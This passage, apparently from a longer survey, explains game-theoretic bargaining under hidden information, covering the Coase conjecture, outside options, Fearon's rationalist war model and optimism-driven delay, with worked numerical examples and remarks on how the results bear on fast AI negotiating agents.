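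- If few accepted, the seller would still think a high valuation likely after a refusal and would certainly ask for 10 again. By asking for slightly less than 10 in the first round, it could then have persuaded more of them to buy at once.

In equilibrium, a high-value buyer accepts the first offer with probability 5/9. High-value buyers who refuse therefore make up 0.6 × 4/9 = 0.267 of all cases, and low-value buyers make up 0.4, so the probability of a high valuation after a refusal is exactly 0.4. The seller is then willing to ask for 10 again. A high-value buyer gains nothing by accepting in either round, so it is indifferent between them.

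The low-value buyer never buys, which wastes 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Delay by high-value buyers wastes another 0.267 × 10 × 0.1 = 0.27. The total waste is about 25% of the average surplus of 7.6. Being able to make a second offer adds to the waste and reduces the seller's earnings to 5.73, from the 6 it would have earned with only one offer.

Ausubel and colleagues give the solution to the same kind of game when the seller can keep making offers forever. A seller refused at 10 can now always try a lower price, and a high-value buyer knows this and waits for it. The seller has to fall back on the plan it rejected before, asking for 4.6 and then 4.

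| Offers allowed | Prices | Low-value buyer | Seller's average gain | Surplus lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10 | Never buys | 6 | 21% |
| Two | 10, then 10 | Never buys | 5.73 | 25% |
| No limit | 4.6, then 4 | Buys in round two | 4.2 | 2% |

### The Coase conjecture

If shorter gaps between rounds raise the discount factor to 0.99, the opening price without a deadline falls to 4.06 and the loss to about 0.2%. The seller still makes only two offers.

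Ronald Coase conjectured something similar in 1972 about a monopolist selling a durable good. Gul, Sonnenschein and Wilson (1985), in *Foundation of Dynamic Monopoly and the Coase Conjecture*, imagine a supplier of mineral water at the spring that can pump at no cost and change the price at will. They proved that, under certain conditions, this seller cannot charge every customer the most they would pay, even though it can run down the whole list of prices in moments. Customers know the price will soon be low, so they wait. The mathematics also covers a seller facing one buyer with a hidden valuation, because the seller's beliefs about that buyer play the same role as a crowd of customers with different valuations.

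For bargaining, the result is clearest when even the buyer's lowest possible valuation exceeds the seller's cost, so both sides know that trade is worthwhile. As the time between offers shrinks, the opening price approaches that lowest valuation. The delay approaches zero because the number of rounds has an upper limit that doesn't depend on how long each round lasts.

Fast agents would then waste almost nothing, though a seller might not welcome the speed. In an example from Ausubel and colleagues, the buyer's valuation is between 0 and 1, the seller's cost is 0, and money loses 10% of its value a year. The seller opens at 4.2% of the highest valuation when it makes weekly offers and at 1.63% when it makes daily offers. By the same formula, an offer every second would bring the opening price below 0.01%. A seller's agent that can revise its price every second is therefore in a weaker position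 than one that can do so only once a year, unless it can prove that it won't revise its price that often.

Human bargaining can take much longer. Strikes in the United States lasted about 40 days on average in the data that Ausubel and colleagues survey, although a union and a firm could exchange offers daily. Ausubel and colleagues conclude that, in this model, long delays require either a limit on how often the parties can make offers or a large difference in their impatience. A strike could also last longer if its cost jumps partway through, for instance when the firm's inventory runs out.

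The conjecture can fail when the buyer's valuation might be as low as the seller's cost, as in the example with weekly and daily offers. The prices in that example assume that the buyer's response depends only on the current price, not on earlier ones. *Reputation in Bargaining and Durable Goods Monopoly* (Ausubel and Deneckere, 1989) proves that without this assumption, a seller making very frequent offers can earn any profit from zero up to what a monopolist with a fixed price would earn. For example, the seller can open near 0.5 and lower its price very slowly. If it ever cuts the price faster, the buyer expects the price to collapse and waits until then to buy. More frequent offers reduce what the seller would earn after such a collapse, so they can sustain delay by giving the seller more reason to keep lowering its price slowly.

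The conjecture can also fail when the buyer has an outside option or when one party may be too stubborn to give in. *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ali, Kartik and Kleiner, 2023) shows that it can fail when the parties bargain over a policy and the party with the veto dislikes both too little and too much change. A legislature can then start with a bill that a moderate president would accept and, if the president refuses it, infer that a bolder bill will pass.

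### Silence as evidence

In screening, the side without the information makes the offers. The informed side can also use delay to signal, by keeping quiet for longer than it would if it had more to gain. In a documentary about the 1984 talks between General Motors Canada and its union, which Ausubel and colleagues cite, a union leader applies this idea when he says he might believe the company had reached its limit after a month, but not after five days.

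Suppose again that the buyer's valuation is either 10 or 4. In a model by Anat Admati and Motty Perry, each side can choose how long to wait before it replies. If a high valuation is likely enough, the seller opens with the price that Rubinstein's players would agree on if the valuation were 10, which is 5 when rounds are very short. A high-value buyer accepts, while a low-value buyer waits and then offers 2, the Rubinstein price for a valuation of 4.

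The silence has to last long enough that a high-value buyer would rather pay 5 now than 2 later. The buyer gains 5 by paying 5 now and would gain 8 by paying 2, so the wait must destroy at least three eighths of that 8. If the only cost of waiting is interest at 10% a year, that takes 4.7 years. If the deal loses a tenth of its value every day, it takes about four and a half days. Faster messages don't shorten the wait, because silence signals a low value only if it destroys more than a high-value buyer would be willing to lose.

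The buyer also has to be unreachable while it is silent. Once it has chosen a long silence, the seller knows that the buyer's valuation is 4, and both would gain by trading at 2 immediately. But if the seller could deliver that offer during the silence, a high-value buyer would go silent too, and silence would no longer signal a low valuation. This kind of signaling may therefore be harder for an agent that reads every incoming message than for one whose principal has switched it off.

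When the two sides can keep alternating offers quickly, the informed side can do best by revealing nothing useful. Ausubel and colleagues call this the Silence Theorem. A buyer that makes a serious offer reveals a relatively high valuation, which the seller then uses against it, whereas a buyer that keeps quiet benefits from falling prices. With valuations spread evenly from 0 to 1 and interest at 10% a year, the result holds whenever offers are less than 21 months apart, provided the buyer responds only to the current price. Software agents would exchange offers much faster than that.

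### When both sides have something to hide

In most of these examples, the buyer knows the seller's cost. In *Durable Goods Monopoly with Incomplete Information*, Ausubel and Deneckere studied the case where the seller's cost is also hidden. They proved that if the lowest-cost seller's opening price is close to its cost, as the Coase conjecture predicts, the probability of trade must fall towards zero.

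Bargaining takes time because sellers can imitate each other. Under the conjecture, a seller with a cost of 0 earns almost nothing, while a seller with a cost of 0.4 asks for more than 0.4. The low-cost seller would therefore pretend its cost was 0.4 unless doing so meant a very long wait. To be believed, the seller whose cost really is 0.4 has to wait so long that hardly any of its surplus is left. As offers become more frequent, the low-cost seller earns even less by being honest, so the wait has to get longer.

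The same paper also constructs much more efficient equilibria in which the price doesn't collapse. Ausubel and colleagues report that, when both valuations are uniformly distributed, a game in which only the seller makes offers has equilibria arbitrarily close to the second-best figure of 84.4%. The speed of the offers alone therefore does not determine whether two agents end up near 84.4% or near zero.

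Cramton's *Strategic Delay in Bargaining with Two-Sided Uncertainty* derives an equilibrium in which both parties begin by saying nothing. Each becomes more pessimistic as the silence continues, because a party with a lot to gain would have made an offer by now. Eventually the party that expects to gain more makes an offer, and its timing reveals that party's valuation. The other party either accepts immediately or waits a little longer and makes a counteroffer, which the first party accepts. Every worthwhile deal goes through after at most two offers.

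When both valuations are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and the minimum time between offers is very short, the parties realise an average surplus of 6/64, or 56% of the maximum. The second-best is 9/64. By Cramton's formulas, a seller at 0.4 and a buyer at 0.6 become ready to make an offer at the same moment, when waiting has already destroyed 88% of their 0.2 surplus. At a discount rate of 10% a year, that takes 21 years. Nobody waits that long, so the model seems more useful for strikes, spoiling goods and other cases where waiting itself causes large losses.

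Cramton also calculates that, at the same 10% rate, moving from daily offers to hourly or minute-by-minute offers changes the parties' payoffs by less than 0.1%.

Delay can persist even when each side can guess the other's valuation accurately. Tsoy's *Alternating-offer bargaining with the global games information structure* studies parties whose valuations are so closely correlated that each can almost infer the other's from its own. In the limit, some equilibria have immediate agreement and others have delay. Feinberg and Skrzypacz (2005), in *Uncertainty About Uncertainty and Delay in Bargaining*, found that a buyer's uncertainty about what the seller believes can cause delay even when only the buyer's valuation is hidden and offers are frequent.

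### Used cars and deadlines

So far, a party's secret has affected only its own gain. But the seller of a used car knows its quality, which also matters to the buyer. Deneckere and Liang (2006), in *Bargaining with Interdependent Values*, analyse a buyer who makes all the offers to such a seller. If the buyer's average valuation across all possible qualities is below the lowest price the owner of the best car would accept, frequent offers lead to bursts of agreement separated by long periods with almost no agreements.

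Suppose half of all cars are bad, worth 0 to their owners and 2 to the buyer, and the other half are good, worth 8 to their owners and 10 to the buyer. Every sale creates a surplus of 2, but the average car is worth only 6 to the buyer, less than the 8 that owners of good cars need. Deneckere and Liang's two-type result, which Ausubel and colleagues set out, implies that when offers are very frequent, a third of the cars, all of them bad, sell immediately at 0.5. The rest sell at 8 after a delay that destroys fifteen sixteenths of their value. Owners of bad cars are indifferent between selling immediately and waiting, since a sixteenth of 8 is 0.5.

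When the buyer can make unlimited offers at machine speed, the parties realise only 37.5% of the surplus. If the buyer could make only one offer, it would bid just above 0 and get all the bad cars, which would realise 50%. Agents that trade data, second-hand equipment or anything else whose quality only the seller knows could lose surplus in the same way.

A deadline causes a different kind of loss, because it makes a final refusal credible. In the two-offer example, the deadline raised the loss from 2% to 25%. If the two offers came a second apart, the 0.27 lost through waiting would disappear, but the seller would still ask for 10 at the end and turn away the low-value buyer, which would waste 21% of the surplus.

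Parties may also wait until just before a deadline to agree. *What Slips the Mind Stalls the Deal* (2025) attributes this to absentmindedness. A party that has lost track of the time may reject a final offer because it expects another, so the other side concedes near the end to save the deal. When the parties can pay each other money, such delays can occur in equilibrium only if both are patient. A program with a clock should not lose track of the time, but an agent that sees only a transcript without timestamps might.

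### What a round costs an agent

In nearly all of these models, waiting reduces a party's gain by a fraction that depends on how much time passes and hardly at all on how many messages the agents exchange. At 10% a year, a one-second delay on a deal with a surplus of $1,000 costs about 0.0003 cents.

Computation and messages cost money even when agents are fast. If generating and reading an offer costs a cent, the computing for a one-second round costs about 3,000 times as much as the lost time. Message costs also have a different effect in theory. Delay can separate high-value from low-value buyers only because it costs high-value buyers more, whereas a cent per message costs every type of buyer the same.

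Ausubel and colleagues describe a model by Perry in which each round has a fixed cost but the passage of time has none, so bargainers can't signal through delay. If the side with the lower cost per round moves first, it effectively makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the side with the higher cost moves first, it leaves without making an offer. Trade therefore happens in the first round or not at all. Agents that are quick but pay for each message might likewise avoid delay but still miss the deals that fail under a single take-it-or-leave-it offer.

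Fixed costs can also change the price drastically. In Rubinstein's full-information game, when each round costs the players a fixed amount, a first proposer with the lower cost takes the entire surplus. In theory, a seller's agent that proposes first and pays 0.1 cents per round could take everything from a buyer's agent that pays 0.2 cents. This is implausible as a forecast, but it shows how sensitive the split can be to costs that seem too small to matter.

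Cramton notes that when waiting and messages both cost something, a party breaks off talks if it expects to gain too little from continuing. The agents lose little surplus each time, since they abandon only deals worth little more than the cost of reaching them, but agents that handle thousands of small purchases would meet such cases often.

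## What changes when the hidden fact is a party's alternative to a deal?

In most of the cases so far, a buyer that missed a deal got nothing. Real bargainers often have an alternative, and its value can be as hard for the other side to observe as a valuation.

### An alternative that both sides can see

Suppose the seller at 0.4 and the buyer at 0.6 know each other's valuations and make alternating offers seconds apart. By Rubinstein's argument, they settle at about 0.5 and gain 0.1 each. If the buyer also has a substitute worth 0.05 and the seller knows it, the price stays at 0.5. The seller can ignore a threat to leave, because the buyer would be giving up 0.1 to get 0.05. If the substitute is worth 0.15, the buyer would leave at 0.5, so the seller has to lower the price to 0.45. Economists call this the outside option principle. An alternative changes the deal only if it is worth more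 than its owner would have got from bargaining without it.

The conventional method gave each party the value of its alternative and then split what remained. This predicts a price of 0.475 when the substitute is worth 0.05, and 0.425 when it is worth 0.15. In *An outside option experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) tested this method's predictions against those of the outside option principle on human bargainers, and the outside option principle did well.

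The right method depends on why the parties are in a hurry. In *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) analyse one model in which the parties are impatient and another in which they fear that the talks will break down. The outside option principle applies in the first. In the second, a breakdown would leave the parties with their alternatives, so even a poor alternative affects the price. For fast software agents, the main risk may be losing the deal to a rival buyer or a dropped connection, so the conventional split could suit them better.

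Watson's *On the Outside-Option Principle with One-Sided Options* finds an odd exception. When leaving would waste almost no surplus, a party with an outside option can end up with much less than it would have got without one.

### Claiming a better offer

If the seller can't see the substitute, a buyer without one can claim to have one worth 0.15. A seller that believed this would cut its price from 0.5 to 0.45, so every buyer would make the claim, and the seller learns nothing from it. If the seller must choose between these two prices, it earns 0.05 for certain at 0.45. At 0.5, it earns 0.1 if the buyer has no substitute and nothing if the buyer does. It therefore asks 0.5 when it thinks the chance of a real substitute is below one half. A truthful buyer then leaves, and the parties lose the 0.05 that a deal would have added.

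If the seller can make only one final offer, a hidden alternative has the same effect as a hidden valuation. The two differ once the seller can make a second offer. A buyer with a low valuation and no alternative loses little by waiting for a lower price, but a buyer who has an alternative must also delay taking it while waiting.

### Why the price stays high

*Outside Options and the Failure of the Coase Conjecture* (Board and Pycia, 2014) studies a seller that can name a new price every round and a buyer that can leave for its alternative in any round. In the earlier screening example, with no limit on the number of offers, the buyer's valuation is 10 with probability 0.6 and 4 otherwise. When the buyer had no alternative, the seller opened at 4.6 and then dropped to 4.

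Now let the buyer leave at any time for an alternative worth 1, which makes its reservation price either 9 or 3. The argument that nobody waits any more goes as follows:

1. The seller never asks for less than 3, because both types would accept 3.
2. A low-value buyer that stays for another round can therefore gain at most 1 by buying then, which is worth 0.9 today. It can have 1 today by leaving, so it doesn't stay.
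3. Any buyer still there in the next round must have the high valuation, so the seller would ask for at least 9.
4. A high-value buyer that waits would therefore also gain at most 1, a round late. It too does better to decide today.

With more than two types, the same reasoning removes the buyer type with the lowest reservation price, then the next lowest, and so on until none is left. Since a buyer that refuses always leaves, the seller has no reason to lower its price. It can charge what it would if it could make only one offer. In this example that price is 9, which earns the seller 0.6 × 9 = 5.4 on average, compared with 3 from selling to everyone.

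| | No alternative | Alternative worth 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Prices | 4.6, then 4 | 9 |
| High-value buyer's gain | 5.4 | 1 |
| Low-value buyer's gain | 0 | 1 |
| Seller's average gain | 4.2 | 5.4 |
| Surplus lost | 2%, through delay | 18%, through exit |

The alternative hurts the buyer that values the item most. Without it, that buyer would have gained 5.4 by waiting for the seller to lower its price, but with it the buyer gains 1. The low-value buyer leaves immediately, although a deal would have been worth 3 more than what it gets elsewhere.

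An alternative worth 0.01 would have much the same effect, since the argument holds as long as the buyer loses something by waiting. Making offers more quickly doesn't save the deal, because a gain of 1 a second from now is still worth slightly less than a gain of 1 now. If the alternative is worth exactly zero, the second step fails and the price collapses, as the Coase conjecture predicts.

In the running case, suppose every buyer has an alternative worth 0.1 and the seller at 0.4 knows this. By the same calculation as before, the seller asks 0.65 and never lowers the price. The buyer at 0.6 leaves, and the parties lose a surplus of 0.1. Board and Pycia offer their result as a reason for the "no haggling" assumption in economic models of shopping, where sellers post a price and customers either take it or try the next shop.

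The result is fragile, though, because it relies on the seller making all the offers, as Fanning (2022) points out in *Outside options, reputations, and the partial success of the Coase conjecture*. It also has the awkward implication that a buyer would never enter the talks if it knew its valuation and could take its alternative before they opened. The lowest type to enter would get no more than its alternative provides, and would get it later. A buyer that could make counteroffers might have a reason to stay in the talks.

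Fanning's model lets both sides name prices and adds a very small chance that either is stubborn and never changes its price. If the possible valuations and stubborn prices are numerous and closely spaced, the parties behave almost as if the seller could make one final offer, subject to a price ceiling. The ceiling is the buyer's lowest possible outside option or half the buyer's lowest possible valuation, whichever is larger. When both amounts are small, the price is low, as Coase would have expected.

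Fanning gives the example of a firm selling custom software, which may know that its product saves the customer a lot but not what competitors have offered. If the software is worth 1 to the customer, and the best rival offer is equally likely to be worth anything between 0 and 1, the firm charges about 0.5. Customers with a rival offer worth more than 0.5 leave almost immediately, though all of them could have gained from a deal. Averaged over all customers, this wastes 1/8, a quarter of the average surplus of 1/2. So under Fanning's changes, customers worth serving still leave, but the seller can no longer charge whatever it likes.

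### An alternative that may still turn up

A buyer's agent that is still waiting for quotes from other suppliers is in a different position, because it has nothing to leave for yet. Hwang and Li let the alternative arrive at a random moment during the talks. Until it does, a low-value buyer stays, so the seller is tempted to cut the price to win it over, and a high-value buyer can wait for the cut. When the seller can make offers very frequently, its opening price approaches

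v − w × μ/(μ + r),

where v is the lowest possible valuation, w is the value of the alternative, μ is how many times a year such an alternative would turn up on average, and r is the annual interest rate. For the buyer with a valuation of 10 or 4 and an alternative worth 1 that takes a month to find on average, at 10% interest, the price is 4 − 12/12.1, or about 3.01. If the buyer already had the alternative, the seller would ask 9.

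The difference is whether the alternative is likely to arrive before the seller's next offer. Board and Pycia's case applies when a buyer's agent can poll every other supplier between two offers. Such an agent would get a better price by searching more slowly if its principal values the item highly.

*Transparency of outside options in bargaining* (Hwang and Li, 2017) compares a seller that sees the buyer's alternative arrive with one that doesn't. If the arrival is public, the buyer leaves as soon as it has the alternative, for the reason Board and Pycia give, and the price before then is low. If it is private, a low-value buyer leaves, but a high-value buyer may keep quiet about its alternative and stay on for a lower price. Staying then suggests a high valuation, while refusing an offer suggests a low one. This gives the seller conflicting evidence about whether to cut the price, which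 can cause extra delay. *A Theory of Bargaining Deadlock* (Hwang, 2013) describes a deadlock over a seller's product of hidden quality, in which the uninformed buyer stops learning and repeats the same randomised offers.

Transparency helps the buyer in this model only if the buyer commits to it before an alternative arrives. Once one has arrived, the buyer would rather hide it, and the seller benefits from that secrecy. A principal could avoid this temptation by instructing its agent in advance to report every rival offer, provided the seller could check that the agent follows the instruction.

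Finding alternatives and learning about them also costs money. *Investing in Outside Options in Bargaining* studies buyers that put effort into getting rival offers so they can negotiate better terms. It notes that a seller that knows a rival offer exists, but not how good it is, may give a larger discount than it needs to. Effort that only changes the price leaves the two parties worse off in total. In *On the Value of Transparency and Information Acquisition in Bargaining*, Gehrig, Levínský and Güth (2019) found that proposers bought too much information about their partners' outside options, and that partners accepted more offers when they could see whether the proposer had bought it.

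### When the alternative is a fight

A buyer that leaves for another supplier gets the same deal there whatever the first seller's costs are. But if two firms fail to settle a lawsuit, or two states fail to settle a border dispute, what each gets depends on the other's strength.

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, treats war as an outside option in this sense. Two players can divide $100 peacefully, or each can pay $20 to fight for all of it with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. Because fighting always destroys something, both would always prefer some peaceful division to war, as long as neither enjoys gambling and the prize is divisible. Fearon asks why rational leaders who know this sometimes fight anyway. One of the two answers he finds convincing is that they have private information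 about their strength or willingness to fight, and a reason to misstate it. He notes that research on lawsuits follows the same logic.

Slantchev and Tarar (2011), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, set out a simple version of this problem. A proposer offers its opponent a share of a prize worth 1, and if the opponent refuses, they fight for the whole prize. Suppose a strong opponent wins with probability 0.6 and a weak one with probability 0.3, and fighting costs each side 0.1. Only the opponent knows whether it is strong or weak. A strong opponent expects 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from a fight and a weak one expects 0.2, so the proposer's two sensible offers are 0.5 and 0.2.

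- Offering 0.5 satisfies both types and leaves the proposer with 0.5 for certain.
- Offering 0.2 satisfies only a weak opponent, which leaves the proposer with 0.8. A strong opponent fights, and the proposer can expect 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3.

If the opponent is strong with probability q, the low offer is worth 0.8(1 − q) + 0.3q = 0.8 − 0.5q, which is more than 0.5 when q is below 0.6. To find this threshold, Slantchev and Tarar's general formula divides the difference between the two chances of winning by that difference plus both sides' costs, which here gives 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6.

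At q = 0.5, the proposer makes the low offer and expects a payoff of 0.55. Half the time the opponent is strong and the two sides fight, which destroys 0.2. The average waste is therefore 0.1, or half of what a guaranteed agreement would have saved.

### How this differs from a hidden valuation

A seller with a cost of 0.4 keeps an item worth 0.4 if the talks fail, whether the buyer's valuation is 0.5 or 0.9. In the conflict, the proposer expects 0.6 from fighting a weak opponent but only 0.3 from fighting a strong one. The opponent's hidden strength therefore changes the proposer's own reservation price, and the proposer learns from a refusal that its position is worse than it thought.

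The surplus is known, however, because an agreement saves 0.2 whoever the opponent is. The proposer doesn't know which divisions both sides would accept. With a weak opponent, the opponent's share has to be between 0.2 and 0.4, and with a strong one it has to be between 0.5 and 0.7. These ranges don't overlap, so no fixed division suits both types, whereas a fixed price can suit every type in a sale where both parties know that trade is worthwhile.

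The proposer doesn't know which type of opponent it faces, so it might still accept a fixed division if that is at least as good on average as fighting. A rule that always avoids a fight must give every opponent at least 0.5, because a weak opponent would claim to be strong if that brought it more. The proposer then gets at most 0.5, while fighting an unknown opponent is worth 0.6 − 0.3q to it, so it would agree to such a rule only if q is at least one third.

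| Chance that the opponent is strong | Proposer's best offer | Chance of a fight | Average waste | Could a voluntary rule guarantee peace? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | No |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 | Yes, an equal split |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | Yes, an equal split |

The fights at q = 0.5 thus come from the proposer's power to set the terms, and a different procedure could prevent them. At q = 0.2, hidden strength alone makes some fighting unavoidable. Fights are most frequent when q is just below the threshold of 0.6, where the proposer is almost worried enough to make the generous offer.

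### Why not just say so?

A strong opponent could announce its strength, but a weak one would gain 0.3 if it made the same announcement and was believed. Fearon proves that if announcements cost nothing and the proposer doesn't choose among demands at random, it makes the same demand whatever the opponent says, so the risk of war is the same as if the opponent had said nothing. In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned Germany's ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders had already told their ambassador in London to expect "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warning barely changed their minds.

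A costly signal, such as mobilising troops or signing an alliance, can be more convincing if a weak state would not risk sending it. But the risk that makes the signal believable can also cause war. In the numerical example, a signal would have to reduce a weak opponent's payoff by at least 0.3 to stop it from bluffing. A strong opponent wouldn't give up any of its payoff to send one, because it gets 0.5 whether the proposer believes it or not. Only the proposer would gain from the signal being believed.

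A party's alternative to a deal can also be strong partly because it is secret. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff thought Japan had about a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked immediately. According to Fearon, Japan's higher estimate came largely from better intelligence and from knowing how far its army had improved. Japan couldn't just announce this, because Russia had no reason to believe it, and a state that reveals its war plans gives the enemy a chance to prepare.

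### Objections to the model

Mark Fey and Kris Ramsay argued in 2007 that models like this one produce war only because their rules forbid another offer. Once a strong opponent refuses 0.2, the proposer knows the opponent is strong and would rather offer 0.5 than fight, and a hotline would let it make that offer.

Slantchev and Tarar reply that this depends on having only two types. In their example with three types, the opponent's chance of winning is 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4, and the proposer assigns the middle type a probability of one third. If the strongest type is unlikely enough, the proposer starts with the lowest offer. After a refusal, it would offer only enough for the middle type, so the strongest type would still fight.

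They also show that if the proposer can always keep the talks going and the opponent can't fight without the proposer's consent, war never occurs. But the proposer also never concedes anything, so the opponent gets less than it could have won by fighting. The opponent's strength matters only if it can end the talks.

This second reply rules out unlimited offers but leaves open how much a few extra offers would help. A weak opponent that expects an offer of 0.5 after refusing 0.2 will also refuse, so refusing no longer shows that an opponent is strong. The proposer then faces the same problem as a seller whose customers are waiting for a price cut.

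*War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so the theory leaves the outbreak of any particular war partly to chance. It compares explaining a single war to explaining why a coin came up heads. In the numerical example, half of the cases at q = 0.5 are predicted to end in a fight, but an observer who knows only what the proposer knows can't tell which ones will.

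Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, doubts that hidden information can explain long wars. A few years of fighting usually give each side a good idea of the other's abilities and resolve, yet of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years. More information doesn't always bring peace, either. Britain made growing concessions in the 1930s while it was unsure what Hitler wanted, then went to war after becoming more confident that it couldn't accept his demands.

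Powell prefers Fearon's other explanation, that the parties can't commit to a deal. Suppose two states divide a prize of 1 this year and another next year. A war in either year costs each side 0.1, and a war now would decide who gets both prizes. The rising state would win with probability 0.3 today and 0.9 next year. By attacking now, the declining state expects 2 × 0.7 − 0.1 = 1.3. If it keeps the peace, it can get at most 1.2, which is all of this year's prize and 0.2 of next year's, because by then the rising state can expect 0.8 from a war. So it attacks, although neither side has any secrets. Both would have preferred an agreement that gave the declining state 0.7 each year, but the rising state would break it next year, once it was stronger.

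The two explanations can apply to the same conflict, and Powell accepts that hidden information matters in the early stages. Hidden information is probably more relevant for agents that bargain over ordinary contracts, because courts can enforce promises about the future. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* gives more weight to commitment problems when states compete to build advanced AI.

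### From armies to AI agents

DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022), in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, apply the conflict model to cooperation between AI systems. They expect private information to cause more failures as developers train agents to negotiate, and they ask what agents could achieve if they could prove facts about themselves. Such proof seems like a remedy for the fights in the numerical example, since a strong party could invite the other side to inspect its army.

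They adapt Slantchev and Tarar's game to show why the strong party might refuse inspection. In their version, the country with hidden strength also has a weak point in one of two places. The other country would lose more by attacking the wrong place than it would gain by attacking the right one, so it doesn't attack when both are equally likely. Inspectors who measure the army will also discover the weak point. A strong country may therefore prefer to keep them out and fight, even though letting them in would prove its strength.

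The example is about imaginary countries, but an AI agent could face the same choice if the evidence for one fact also revealed others. A company's agent that opens its files to show that it would win in court might reveal which of its claims is easiest to attack. DiGiovanni and Clifton propose letting an agent make its disclosure conditional on how the other side has committed to respond.

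## What if the parties hold different beliefs, or misjudge each other's beliefs?

Nearly all the models discussed so far give both parties the same prior. A proposer may not know whether its opponent is strong, but both sides agree on how common strong opponents are. Real bargainers, including AI agents trained by different companies, may start with different priors. A party may also be unsure what the other side believes, or whether the other side will ever concede.

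### Two sides that both expect to win

Suppose two firms dispute a sum of 100. A court will award all of it to one of them, and a trial costs each side 10. Each firm thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, so each expects 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60 from a trial and will not settle for less. Their demands add up to 120, more than the 100 in dispute, so they go to court and spend 20 that any settlement would have saved.

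Here each firm knows the other's estimate and thinks it is wrong, and neither has a secret. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that people who share a prior must have the same estimate if their estimates are common knowledge between them. But if the firms have different priors, they can tell each other everything they know and still disagree.

*Bargaining with Optimism* (Yildiz, 2010) gives the general condition. No settlement is possible when the gap between the two sides' estimates of one party's chance of winning exceeds their combined costs as a share of the stake. The firms put the first firm's chance at 0.7 and 0.3, a gap of 0.4, but their combined costs are only 0.2 of the stake. If both had put it at 0.7, any settlement giving the first firm between 60 and 80 would have suited both.

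Gaps this large may be common. Yildiz reports Watanabe's estimates from malpractice cases in Florida between 1985 and 1999. At the outset, the average plaintiff put its chance of winning at 96%, the average defendant put the plaintiff's chance at 30%, and the true chance was about 50%. Watanabe inferred these beliefs by fitting a bargaining model to the cases, so the estimates are accurate only if the model is roughly right.

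Going to court makes sense by the firms' own estimates, because the payoffs they expect total 120. The waste shows up only in the actual payoffs, which total 80 whoever wins.

The court's decision rule also affects whether the firms settle. Suppose the firms disagree about how the judge will see the evidence. The first thinks there is a 70% chance that the judge will find its case 60% convincing and a 30% chance that the judge will find it 40% convincing. The second thinks those chances are 30% and 70%. If the judge must award everything to the stronger side, the result is the dispute above. But if the judge divides the 100 in proportion to the evidence, the first firm expects to receive 54, and the second expects the first to receive 46. After costs, both would accept any settlement that gives the first firm between 44 and 56. Andreoni and Madoff, whose argument Yildiz sets out, found in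 theory and in experiments that winner-take-all rules magnify the effects of optimism.

### When optimism alone causes delay

The two firms are optimistic about how a court would rule. In ordinary haggling, a party that waits hopes for a better deal from the same counterpart, so optimism explains delay much less well.

Yildiz's *Bargaining Without a Common Prior* studies parties who disagree about who will make the offers. Making the offer is valuable because the other side must accept it or lose another round. Suppose a surplus of 1 keeps 60% of its value each round and disappears after round two. Each party is certain that it will make the last offer and can then claim everything that is left, so each expects 0.6 from waiting. To agree now, they would need 1.2 between them, which is more than the surplus, so they wait and lose 0.4.

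Now suppose the talks can last four rounds and each party is certain that it will make every remaining offer. Working backwards:

- In round four, whoever makes the offer takes everything.
- In round three, each party expects to take everything in the next round, so they don't agree.
- In round two, both know that a refusal means waiting until round four, which is worth 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Whoever makes the offer has to give up 0.36 and keeps 0.64.
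- In round one, each expects to be the one that keeps 0.64 in the next round, which is worth 0.384 now. The two claims add up to 0.768, so the parties agree at once.

They are at least as optimistic as before, but because they foresee disagreement in round three, they have less to be optimistic about in round two. Yildiz proves that if the parties will stay optimistic for long enough, they agree immediately. The theorem covers optimism about shares in a future agreement, so it doesn't apply to the two firms. Delay also returns when a deadline is near, as in the two-round case. According to the later survey, optimistic parties can lose about half the surplus by waiting for a deadline.

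### Waiting to be proved right

Optimism can cause long delays if the parties expect to learn. In *Waiting to Persuade* (Yildiz 2004), both sides update their beliefs as they watch who gets to make each offer. Each thinks it has the stronger position and expects the evidence to persuade the other to accept its terms, so both wait.

Suppose each party starts out as confident as if it had seen itself make eight of the last ten offers, and the surplus shrinks by 0.1% a round. By the bounds in Yildiz's survey, which correct an error in the 2004 paper, the parties settle between rounds 44 and 67 and lose roughly 4% to 6.5% of the surplus. With other parameter values, the loss can reach about 17%.

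Both parties can work out the settlement date in advance, but they can't sign that day's deal now because its terms depend on who makes the offers in the meantime, and each party expects to make most of them. This delay is certain, whereas when hidden valuations cause delay, some types usually settle at once.

Each party settles once further evidence would change the other's mind too slowly to justify waiting, even though they still disagree a good deal. In the example, their optimism would take almost 6,000 rounds to become too small ever to cause delay. Firmly held beliefs can even prevent delay. If each party were just as confident but held its views as firmly as if it had seen itself make 480 of 600 offers, they would agree immediately.

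If each round still brought as much evidence, making the rounds a hundred times shorter would cut the loss in the example to under 1%. But news about a judge's leanings or the state of a market doesn't arrive faster when agents exchange offers faster.

### Not knowing what the other side knows

In the earlier example of a seller with no costs and a buyer with a valuation of 10 or 4, frequent offers brought the price down to about 4 with almost no delay, as the Coase conjecture predicts. Feinberg and Skrzypacz add the possibility that the seller already knows the buyer's valuation is 10, and the buyer can't tell whether the seller knows.

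Suppose an uninformed seller thinks the valuation is 10 with probability 0.6, and a high-value buyer thinks the seller is equally likely to be informed or uninformed. If they could always agree almost immediately, three things would follow:

- An informed seller would hold out for nearly 10 and soon get it.
- An uninformed seller could pretend to be informed for a moment, sell to high-value buyers at nearly 10, and then drop to 4 for the rest. It would earn 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6, which is the whole surplus it can expect.
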